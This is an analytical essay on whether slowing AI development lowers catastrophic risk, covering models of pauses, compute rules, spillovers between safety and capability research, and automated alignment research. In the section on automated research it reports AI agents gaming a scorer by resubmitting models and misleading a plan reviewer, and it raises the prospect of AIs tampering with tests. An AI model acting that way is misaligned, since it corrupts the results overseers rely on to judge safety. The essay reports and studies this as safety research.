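A common argument for slowing technology in general is that progress has raised the risk of human extinction, through nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI, so faster progress must raise it further. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) replied in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress brings the dangerous period forward but also gets people through it sooner.

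In their simplest case, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, *A*. One level might include both nuclear weapons and the means of deterring their use, or both engineered viruses and vaccines. Write δ(*A*) for the yearly risk at level *A*, and *Ȧ* for the speed at which technology advances. A society spends 1/*Ȧ* years on each unit of progress, so the risk it accumulates over the whole future is

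*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

and its chance of surviving is e^(−*X*). Speed is in the denominator, so going faster makes the total smaller. If a stretch of technology carries a risk of 1 percent a year and takes 20 years to cross, *X* is 0.2 and the chance of getting through is about 82 percent. Crossing it in 10 years raises the chance to about 90 percent. The yearly risk may well go up at first, because people reach the dangerous levels earlier, but the sum over all years still goes down.

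This requires the strong assumptions that technology keeps advancing without limit and that the danger falls fast enough for total risk over time to be finite. If the total is infinite, a catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary speedup doesn't change whether it happens. Catastrophe is also eventually certain if a society permanently stops advancing at any level of technology that carries some risk, which agrees with Bostrom's rejection of a permanent halt. Speeding up now and slowing down later could either raise or lower the risk.

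The model also has only one technology variable, *A*, so its argument is about the speed of technology as a whole. Differential technological development changes the mix of technologies. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still want to hold back engineered viruses while vaccine research goes ahead.

The conclusion changes if protection improves with time instead of with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave an example in which the yearly risk is the level of technology, *A*, multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is the number of years from now. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total risk is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Protection improves at the same pace in both cases, so the difference comes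 entirely from the faster growth of technology. AI safety research is somewhat like this, insofar as it needs time that extra funding can't replace.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model step risk, which they call transition risk, as a yearly danger from making discoveries that grows with speed raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, halving the speed halves the total risk. This would happen if experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another. For instance, laboratories that train untested models at the same time can't learn from one another's accidents first.

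Trammell and Aschenbrenner nevertheless thought that good policy strengthens the case for speed. They claimed that if a planner regulated technology optimally, faster progress would probably lower total risk or leave it unchanged, even if the planner cared little about the distant future. As people grow richer, they lose less by giving up some consumption for safety and have more to lose in a catastrophe. If people expect fast growth, their future is also worth more, so they choose stricter protection at any given level of technology.

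AI has no such planner at present. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled laboratories that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the danger that their speed adds. In the model, three racing laboratories get through the critical period of AI development in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule on how much compute they may use for research. The calibration is illustrative, but one would expect laboratories to go faster without such a rule when most of the harm falls on other people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result therefore gives little reason to think that a race will move at a safe speed. Their accounting of state risk still applies, so anyone who wants to slow AI has to show that the extra months bring enough protection to outweigh it.

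### What a month of waiting is worth

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes this trade-off precise. It follows the same imaginary laboratory as his work on compute allocation over the same 18 months. Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of that period to 1 at its end. The catastrophe is again a loss of control over AI, and its hazard, the monthly chance that it happens if it hasn't happened yet, is

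λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ*] × e^(−*S*)

Here *h*(*F*) is the state risk per month of having a model of capability *F*. *k*(*F*) is the step risk per unit of capability gained, and *Ḟ* is the number of units gained per month, so their product is the step risk per month. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks in the same proportion. Gan measures *S* by its effect, so that adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to it halves the hazard of every later model.

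Adding up the hazard over all months gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). In Gan's scenario, *H* is 1.386 at full speed, so the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Half of *H* comes from state risk and half from step risk. Development speeds up so much towards the end that three quarters of the hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months.

These numbers are judgments, not estimates, as Gan says. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and he notes that others put the danger much lower. Surveys of AI researchers, for instance, report medians of 5 to 10 percent. He set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in compute meanwhile, would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, the figure the AI Futures Project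 gives for a strict safety regime. At that setting, a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. So Gan partly built in the finding that an early pause helps. The model is more informative about when a pause helps, and about how weak safety research would have to be before a pause stopped helping.

Gan's value of a month's pause, in cumulative hazard saved, is

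*v* = *mA* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in the month, *A* is now the cumulative hazard still ahead (and no longer the level of technology), and *w* is the hazard of standing still. Knowledge removes about the same fraction of every later hazard, so its benefit is *m* times *A*. During the pause nobody advances the frontier, so step risk stops and *w* consists only of the current model's state risk, *h*(*F*)e^(−*S*). The formula assumes that the laboratory afterwards repeats the development path it would have followed anyway.

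At the start, *m* is 0.086 and *A* is 1.386, so a month of learning reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.119. The early model is fairly harmless, and *w* is only 0.002. The net reduction is therefore 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points.

Waiting becomes harder to justify as the laboratory advances, because less hazard lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce and the model in hand becomes more dangerous. By month 15.9, *A* has fallen to about 0.93, and a month of learning reduces hazard by about 0.08. The hazard of standing still has grown about 35-fold and is also about 0.08, so a pause at the usual safety share no longer reduces total hazard. In month 17, another month of waiting would add about 0.18 of hazard and prevent less than 0.06.

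The date when a pause stops being worthwhile depends somewhat on what the laboratory does with its idle chips. If it moves them from capability research to safety research, a pause is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, safety researchers learn only half as fast as usual, and a pause is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

This counts against the plan of running at full speed and stopping just before the danger becomes serious. But it assumes that a paused laboratory cannot reduce the state risk from its latest model. In Gan's model, that risk is the same however much compute goes to customers. If developers could withdraw a dangerous model, or keep it under much tighter control while they studied it, *w* would be smaller and a late pause would look better. *w* wouldn't fall to zero, because researchers would still have to run the model and someone might steal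 it.

### A year's pause at the start

The best case for slowing in Gan's scenario is a 12-month pause at the beginning, with all the compute from capability research moved to safety research. Safety's share of compute rises from 5 to 55 percent, but because of diminishing returns, researchers learn only 2.16 times as fast. After a year, they have cut every later hazard to about 11 percent of what it would have been. The remaining hazard falls from 1.386 to about 0.149, and the year of waiting adds about 0.011. The total corresponds to a 15 percent probability of catastrophe, down from 75 percent.

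After the pause, the laboratory follows its original development path exactly a year late. Its compute has meanwhile quadrupled, so work that would have taken half of its chips a year earlier now takes only an eighth. If it instead starts the pause six weeks later and afterwards gives capability research half of its compute rather than an eighth, development goes faster and the risk is 20 percent.

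The pause works best at the start partly because Gan assumes that safety knowledge keeps all its value and that researchers learn equally well from weak and strong models. McAleese had suggested that alignment work becomes more relevant as the first superintelligence gets closer, which would favour a later pause. Gan tested this by varying both assumptions. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, the best starting date is still month 0. If half of all knowledge fades as models improve, the best date moves to month 2.1, but the gain is negligible. Waiting much longer is worthwhile only if both are true, in which case a pause in month 9.2 lowers the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. So even on assumptions that favour waiting, pausing too early adds about 3 percentage points of risk, much less than pausing too late.

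### When safety research achieves little

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so Gan also tried different values for its productivity and compared several rules. One rule, compute floors, reserves minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. In the scenario, safety gets 25 percent and capability research is left with 7.7 percent, which delays the final AI by a year. Another rule allows capability research to use only AI models that are 21 months old. A safety floor moves compute from customers to safety research and takes none from capability research, so it is the closest of these rules to speeding up safety without slowing anything.

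The table shows the change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. Gan rescaled the dangers in each column so that the risk at full speed is always 75 percent.

| Rule | Safety research as productive as Gan assumes | A quarter as productive | No useful safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
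| Capability research limited to old models | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Safety floor taken from customers | −29.1 | −7.4 | 0 |

A fall of 29.1 points corresponds, by Gan's formulas, to a safety share of about 25 percent. The compute floors produce the same share, so the difference in risk between them and the safety floor comes from slowing. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, speeding it alone lowers the risk to about 46 percent, and slowing capability research as well lowers it to about 16 percent. At a quarter of that productivity, slowing still lowers the risk by about 8 more points. If safety research achieves nothing, the safety floor wastes customers' compute but does no harm, while the compute floors raise the risk to about 80 percent because the laboratory spends longer at every level of capability.

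Slowing multiplies whatever safety researchers achieve, but it also prolongs exposure to the hazard. Gan's companion paper on compute allocation calculates when the added exposure outweighs the benefit. He starts with a laboratory that already gives safety research nearly 15 percent of its compute, then splits the effect of taking a little compute from capability research into the hazard removed by extra learning time and the hazard added by longer exposure. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the hazard removed is 1.002 and the hazard added is 0.183. At a tenth of that productivity, the figures are 0.555 and 0.900. They are equal at about 16 percent of the assumed productivity. Below that level, judged by danger alone, taking chips from capability research is worse than taking them from customers.

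Taken literally, this result implies that people who despair of safety research should be the ones who oppose a slowdown, though in practice they are often the ones who most want AI development to stop. This is because every rule in the table ends with the laboratory finishing the most dangerous AI, which a lasting halt would prevent. The first model in the scenario carries a hazard of 0.00235 a month, so even with no safety research, people could live with it for about 49 years before accumulating as much hazard as in 18 months at full speed. Pessimists therefore have reason to oppose a slow advance toward the most dangerous AI, but they can consistently want development to stop.

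A cap on monthly risk has a similar weakness. Gan studied a cap of 4.8 percent a month for the whole industry, under which a laboratory has to slow down whenever the hazard reaches the limit. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as he assumes, the laboratory needs 52 more months, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 20 percentage points because the lower monthly risk continues for many more months.

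Delay alone does little to meet the same cap unless researchers learn more about safety. Before counting any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk is 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve it nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all the laboratory's chips, so they need at least 17.2 months. He also assumes that a rival would catch up if any milestone came more than a year late, which leaves 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no schedule can meet both the cap and the deadline.

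### Overhang

In one entry of the table, a year's pause lowers the risk by nearly 5 points even though safety researchers learn nothing. This seems odd, because such a pause should only add a year of exposure.

The cause is overhang, the computing power or ideas that pile up during a slowdown and allow a faster jump when it ends. In Gan's model, the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing at the usual pace whether or not it uses them for capability research. After a 12-month pause at the start, it has four times the compute, and research at first goes twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause. The laboratory finishes only about 5 months late because, once it resumes, it covers the whole range of capability in a little over 11 months.

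Most of the danger is near the top of that range, and the laboratory now spends less time there. Gan calculated that the pause adds 0.028 of cumulative hazard while the laboratory waits with its early, fairly safe model, and removes 0.201 later. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody learns anything during the pause. The benefit disappears if the pause begins after month 12.8. A pause that begins in month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 percentage points, because the laboratory then spends the year with a dangerous model.

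People usually cite overhang as a reason against a pause. As Gan notes, the AI Futures Project warns that chips left unused under an international agreement could make progress extremely fast once the agreement ended. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence also lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. Gan's result comes from the same mechanism, but Gan disagrees with both about whether a faster jump is more dangerous than a slow one.

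Gan assumes that step risk per month is proportional to speed, so covering the same distance faster adds no step risk. If step risk per month instead grew with the square of speed, as with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's ζ of 2, the result would reverse. Gan's scenario splits risk evenly, so a stretch of development might carry one unit of state risk and one of step risk. A laboratory that crossed it twice as fast would then face half a unit of state risk but two units of step risk, for a total of 2.5 instead of 2. Any other increase in speed would also raise the total above 2. Overhang would then make every later stretch more dangerous, and only learning during the pause could justify pausing.

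Very fast progress is probably more dangerous per step, since developers have less time to test each model before they build the next, but nobody knows by how much. The benefit of a pause without learning is therefore a weak reason for pausing, but it shows that when a delay happens can matter as much as how long it lasts. Compute floors spread the added time over all levels, including the most dangerous ones, whereas an early pause adds all of it while the model in use is least dangerous.

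### Who gives up the compute

The safety floor takes away some of the computing power that answers customers' questions and writes their code, a loss that a table of risks leaves out. Slowing capability research also means that customers get better models later. In a companion paper, Gan measures both losses by the value of the services customers go without, and asks which source of extra safety compute removes more danger for the same loss.

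When only a small loss to customers is allowed, taking compute from them for safety research works nearly as well as any other option. Gan allowed a loss equal to about two months of the services customers would normally receive during the 18-month period. If the laboratory spreads this loss evenly, it can raise safety's share of compute from 5 to nearly 15 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 58 percent. If more of the loss comes early, the risk falls to 51 percent, with safety research starting at over a third of the compute and returning to 5 percent halfway through the range of capability. Starting early helps because what researchers learn early protects everything that comes later, and because customers lose less while the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models. Letting the laboratory slow capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

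Within the model, this is good evidence for speeding up safety research and leaving the rest alone, but only if the effort is modest. If customers give up three times as much, the best plan without slowing leaves a risk of 36 percent, and the best plan with some slowing leaves 34 or 28 percent. At six times as much, the figures are 30 percent without slowing and 21 or 14.5 percent with it. Each new cut hurts customers more once they have lost most of their compute, so slowing research becomes the less harmful way to reduce risk further.

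The lower figure in each pair applies if customers can't use the compute that capability research frees when it ends. If they can use all of it at once, finishing late hurts them a great deal, because they wait longer for half the laboratory's chips as well as for a better model. Gan found that when the sacrifice is small, slowing research is the less harmful source only if customers would end up with less than 63.5 percent of the compute.

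The answer also depends on what share of compute goes to research. The larger that share, the less delay results from moving one percentage point of compute away from research. If capability research takes more than 64 percent, slowing it is the better source of compute, however much customers can use. Gan's figures from Anthropic's accounts put the share not spent on paying customers at no less than 62 percent in 2025 and no less than 73 percent in the first half of 2026, one minimum below the threshold and one above it. Since that share covers more than research, he acknowledges that the true research share may still be below 64 percent. Because the conclusion can change from one set of accounts to the next, it is a poor basis for a general rule in favour of either source.

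Much lower risks are possible in Gan's model, but customers lose much more. His most cautious plan puts all compute into safety research for a year, then repeats the original development path with every spare chip still on safety. The remaining risk is 2 percent if safety research is as productive as he assumes, and 8 percent if it is about 70 percent as productive. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Under a plan with 7.5 months of learning, they lose 4.1 percent over five years, though about half of what they would have received in the first two. That plan leaves a risk of 8 percent, but it stays within the monthly cap only if safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes. A regulator who doubts that it will be needs the more cautious plan, with its larger loss to customers.

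### Waiting to find out whether a technology is dangerous

Gan's laboratory knows how dangerous each level of capability is and is unsure only about how well safety research works. In reality, people are also unsure about the danger, and waiting may help them learn how great it is. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) studied only this reason for slowing.

Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by doing from learning by waiting. People learn by doing when they scale a technology up and see what happens, and by waiting when they keep it at the same scale and its effects become clear over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can scale the technology back down, which makes learning by doing risky. Learning by waiting delays the benefits if the technology turns out to be good.

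Waiting can be worthwhile even when a technology looks beneficial on average, but as with Gan's pause, that depends on what people learn in the meantime. Suppose a technology is equally likely to bring a benefit of 30 a year or a harm of 20 a year, for ten years, and that nobody can undo it. Introducing it at once has an expected value of 50. If a year's wait would reveal which kind it is, people can introduce it only if it is good, and the expected value rises to 135 (half of nine years at 30). If the wait would reveal nothing, they would introduce it a year later with the same odds, and the expected value would fall to 45.

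A company may know more than its regulator, and may want to go faster than is good for everyone else because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. This is a cap on how far the company may scale the technology by a given date, which the regulator raises or holds as evidence comes in. The regulator can find the right cap without knowing what the company knows, by working out how fast it would go if it controlled the technology itself. If the company goes slower than the cap, this doesn't harm anyone else, because a company more eager than the public would slow down only if it had seen a reason for caution.

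They also show that, where the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy that both offers that guarantee and never gives a regulator reason to abandon it later. That is an advantage over a fixed schedule, which a government might regret as soon as the evidence changed. But the proof assumes that the regulator can fully enforce the cap and can see how far the company has gone.

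Funding more safety research may not be a substitute for a speed limit of this kind, because some side effects of a technology only become visible with time, however much is spent on research. Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model to a technology that people can make safe, for instance through AI safety research or new laws, where doing so can become harder as the scale grows. Waiting at a small scale then lets people both learn about the danger and remove it while that is still fairly easy. However, their model does not include a catastrophe that ends everything. In the model, waiting delays the benefits and prolongs whatever harm the technology already does at its present scale, so waiting is best suited to an early stage of development, when that harm is still small.

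## When safety research and capability research cannot be separated

The same work often advances both safety research and capability research, but in the calculations so far, the speed of either can change without affecting the other. A spillover is progress in safety research that also advances capabilities, or the reverse. For example, a technique that makes a model better behaved may also make it a better product. Slowing the training of stronger models may also leave safety researchers without the models they need.

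### When safety research speeds up capabilities

The best-known dispute about spillovers concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it would help with alignment. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release, according to analysts at the bank UBS.

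Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people judge its actions and train it on their judgments. A serious weakness is that people may approve of answers that only look good. But in 2017 most machine learning researchers thought human judgments were too expensive to train on at all, so few cared about what would go wrong afterwards. Christiano wanted to get the basic version working so that people would study its failures. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need most of the same tools.

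He thought the harm was small. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to make AI more capable, so they probably contribute little to its progress. His wild guess was that his own work had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Christiano's main critic in the comments thought that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it had a free, convenient chat interface and a better underlying model, and that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well as RLHF. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he considered too badly behaved to be a viable product. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If that guess is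 right, Bing is some evidence that RLHF mattered more than Christiano claimed, but neither of them had a comparison that isolated its effect.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the size of the effect than their tone suggested. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that the $10 billion would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money was three to five times as likely as the average industry dollar to speed up advanced AI, which would raise the estimate to three to ten weeks.

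The stock model treats safety knowledge as the yearly rate of learning multiplied by the time left. If the dangerous system was five years away, losing ten weeks to RLHF shortened the remaining time by about 4 percent. RLHF was then a net gain for safety if it made safety research more than about 4 percent more productive over those years. If only two weeks were lost, the required improvement was less than 1 percent. Christiano's case is plausible on those numbers, though they leave out whatever ChatGPT did to make companies race one another.

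Another objection in the same discussion was that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, he was responsible for the harm. Christiano answered that most research only makes things happen sooner, and that this matters. He is right, but it matters for the harm as well as the benefit, so the two still have to be compared.

Ordinary spillovers are much less worrying because safety research is so much smaller than capability research. Suppose a laboratory does 6 units of safety work and 94 of capability work a year, the proportions in which Anthropic reported using its research compute. One more unit of safety work speeds up safety research by about 17 percent. To cancel that gain, the same project would also have to speed up capability research by 17 percent, which is equivalent to adding nearly 16 units of capability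 work. Few safety projects can produce 16 times as much capability progress as safety progress. RLHF is a hard case because a popular product attracts other people's money, and the amount doesn't depend on the size of the original project.

Spillovers are also a reason to combine speeding up safety research with slowing capability research. If a safety project speeds up capability research by 1 percent, slowing it by the same amount removes the side effect and keeps the safety benefit. Someone who rejects all slowing has to accept the side effect or give up the project.

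### Safety tests that measure capability

A funder who wants to speed up safety research has to be able to recognise it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the usual safety tests measure anything different from general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the single combination of scores that best separated the models. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, as each model's capabilities score.

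Next they ranked the same models by various safety benchmarks, and measured how well that ranking agreed with the ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. In every case, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
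|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Refusing harmful requests disguised by human-written tricks | Human jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
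| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity part | −87.5% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. By this measure, the first three tests in the table are as much tests of capability as the capability benchmarks are. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher score on one of these benchmarks and present it as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

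These correlations show that more capable models tend to score higher, which can happen without any safety research, so they do not show that safety research speeds up capabilities. Even a test with a high correlation can be useful for comparing methods on a single model. The Brier score, for instance, measures both a model's accuracy and how well it judges its own accuracy. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent, so it is of little use for finding which model judges its own limits best. But if researchers try two ways of teaching one model to express doubt, the score may well show which works better.

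The study therefore gives more reason to doubt the labels than the research. Its models date from 2024 or earlier, so the specific numbers are out of date. But a foundation that rewards grantees for higher scores on a benchmark like TruthfulQA can still unknowingly fund capability research. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would have this problem, and recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

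The negative numbers mean that the more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that would help someone make a weapon. This matters to the case for slowing AI because, where capability itself makes a danger worse, faster capability research leaves safety researchers with more to do.

### When slowing capabilities slows safety research

Safety researchers depend on capability research to produce the systems they study. Christiano expected most of the useful safety work to come from people working with systems close to being dangerous, because only those systems would show the failures that matter, such as deceiving their developers during training. It seems to follow that slowing capability research would also slow safety research and achieve little.

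Slowing AI development can leave safety researchers knowing more when a dangerous model arrives, even if they learn faster from more capable models. Suppose a laboratory releases three models, a year apart, and a dangerous fourth model a year after the third. Researchers make 10 discoveries a year by studying the first model, 20 with the second and 40 with the third, so they have made 70 when the dangerous model arrives. If the laboratory works at half the speed, they have each model for two years and make 140 discoveries. After three years they have made only 40, compared with 70 at full speed, but the dangerous model is still three years away.

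Even if researchers can learn only from the best model available, slowing development gives them longer with each model, so they know more at every level of capability. This doesn't hold if the slowdown comes from a rule that denies them access to the models or takes away their chips. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, considers this problem one of the trickiest parts of capability restraint, his term for deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the development of AI capabilities. Restraint is meant to buy time for alignment research, so it has to let that research continue, and he thinks proposals to shut down nearly all AI development can overlook this.

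Safety researchers also increasingly need strong models to do some of their work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how much of this work Claude Opus 4.8 could do. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model. The paper covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. For each failure, five AI agents tried to retrain a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, to misbehave less.

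An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results and kept going for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving. They never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. The scoring program also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

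For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, these methods made the models safer in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, and gave each person up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. But the humans had only one attempt and never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

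The agents also relied heavily on earlier human research. Ninety-eight percent of the methods they proposed against sycophancy had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on human work published in 2023. Ninety-five percent of those they proposed against power-seeking used preference optimization, a family of methods that grew out of RLHF. This gives some support to Christiano's claim that later safety work would need RLHF. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research in a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, down from 29.4 percent, but the test was run only once with the survey and once without it.

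The requirement to preserve capability is the part of the design most relevant to spillovers. The agents made models safer without making them much more or less useful in other ways, as measured by three benchmarks, so at least some safety research can advance separately from capability research. But the automation is not specific to safety. The agents propose a training method, run it and keep whatever scores best, and a company could presumably set them to work on capability benchmarks.

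Safety researchers' reliance on strong models to do some of their work also affects what kind of slowdown makes sense. A ban on training stronger models would still let them use Claude Opus 4.8, but a ban on using AI in research would not.

### How far people can trust automated safety research

Developers hope eventually to use each generation of AI to align the next. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model by Epoch AI's index of benchmark results (158 points against 156). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet had been working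 to raise the early version's score on that same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents in the main experiment cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and in 8 it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of these attempts were among the reported methods. But the agents didn't try very hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warned that an AI optimizing harder for a high score might tamper with the tests themselves.

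A fixed benchmark exposes many of a bad researcher's mistakes, because a method that doesn't work gets a low score. Much of alignment research has no such benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argued that alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues worried that, even if no AI was trying to sabotage the work, research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then build the next generation of AI in the false belief that they had made it safe.

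How safe an AI needs to be depends on the job developers give it. A model that suggests training methods for a benchmark to score can be fairly unreliable without doing much harm. A model that judges whether its successor is safe has to be far more trustworthy, because its mistakes may pass directly into the next generation. As AI takes over more of the research, safety research gets faster, but developers also need to know more about safety before they can rely on the results.

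Carlsmith considers automated alignment research very important because human researchers are too few and too slow. He still thinks capability restraint matters, since AI would need time even if it did all the alignment work. The stock model supports this view. If automation makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research five times as fast, researchers will know only half as much about safety when the dangerous system arrives as they would have known without automation. To make up the difference, they would then have to double the speed of safety research or halve the speed of capability research.

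### Whether safety research has to go step by step

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued that slower economic growth might be good for "friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably pursues good ends, even though it would slow both safety and capability research. He expected work on friendly AI to be mathematical and to depend on a long series of insights, each building on the last. He thought dangerous AI was easier to assemble from many separate pieces, so its developers could make better use of the extra people and computing power that growth supplies. He did not propose deliberately slowing the world economy, which he thought would have little effect and might be risky, but he wished for a world in which dangerous AI was due in 2055 rather than 2035.

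This premise can reverse the effect of slowing both kinds of work in the two-date example. With the danger due in 5 years and the protection in 8, slowing both to half speed widened the gap. But suppose again that nobody can shorten 6 of the 8 years, this time because each step builds on the last. The other 2 years of protective work, and all of the dangerous work, go faster or slower in proportion to the number of people doing them. If a recession halves the staff of both, the danger arrives in 10 years. The protection takes 6 years plus 4, so the gap disappears. Doubling everyone's staff instead widens the gap, because the danger then arrives in 2.5 years and the protection in 7.

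Katja Grace (2013), in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, replied that growth should help step-by-step research. If the population stays about the same while the economy grows, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can take a problem further before somebody else has to start over. She compares this to slowing down time. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if growth mainly pays for more researchers and computers, and Grace's is strongest if growth mainly makes each researcher faster.

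In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai offered a version of the argument that doesn't need the premise about steps. Suppose that dangerous AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and that people do 10 units a year on dangerous AI and 1 on friendly AI. Without growth, dangerous AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5 percent a year, it arrives in about 35. Either way, people will have done only 100 of the 2,000 units of work on friendly AI by then, but growth leaves 65 fewer years in which something, such as the spread of concern about AI, could change the proportions.

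Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's argument needed too many things to be true at once, including that advanced AI would arrive fairly soon and that the outcome would depend mainly on a theory of how an AI could keep its goals while improving itself. The first assumption looks much more plausible in 2026 than it did in 2013. The second is less relevant to the safety research that Chen and colleagues automated, which consists of quick experiments on trained models. Their five agents tried hundreds of ideas in parallel, so safety research does not seem especially sequential for failures that a benchmark can measure.

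AI agents are also an extreme case of Grace's faster researcher. They could remove the old bottleneck, but that depends on what the sequential steps consist of. In the earlier example, 6 of the 8 years of protective work have to be done step by step. With agents that do all thinking ten times as fast, the danger would arrive in half a year. If the 6 years were all thinking, the protection would take 0.8 years, leaving a gap of less than four months. If they were spent waiting for experiments to finish, the protection would still take 6.2 years, and people would face the danger without it for 5.7 years.

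Chen and colleagues gave a reason to fear something like the second case. Their experiments took half an hour each, but more serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Capability researchers get feedback more easily, so Chen and colleagues were concerned that alignment might improve more slowly than capability. Yudkowsky's conclusion could therefore still hold if research is automated, although the delay would come from long experiments rather than a shortage of insight. If so, slowing capability research would reduce alignment's lag far more than adding automated researchers would.

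### Technologies that people sort in opposite ways

Both halves of the principle assume that someone can tell which technologies are dangerous. Nielsen found that well-informed people often think the answer is obvious but give opposite answers. For example, Ronald Reagan wanted to build a shield against long-range missiles, and many analysts argued that a country with such a shield would be more likely to strike first because it would have less to fear from retaliation. The shield might also frighten the other side into acting rashly.

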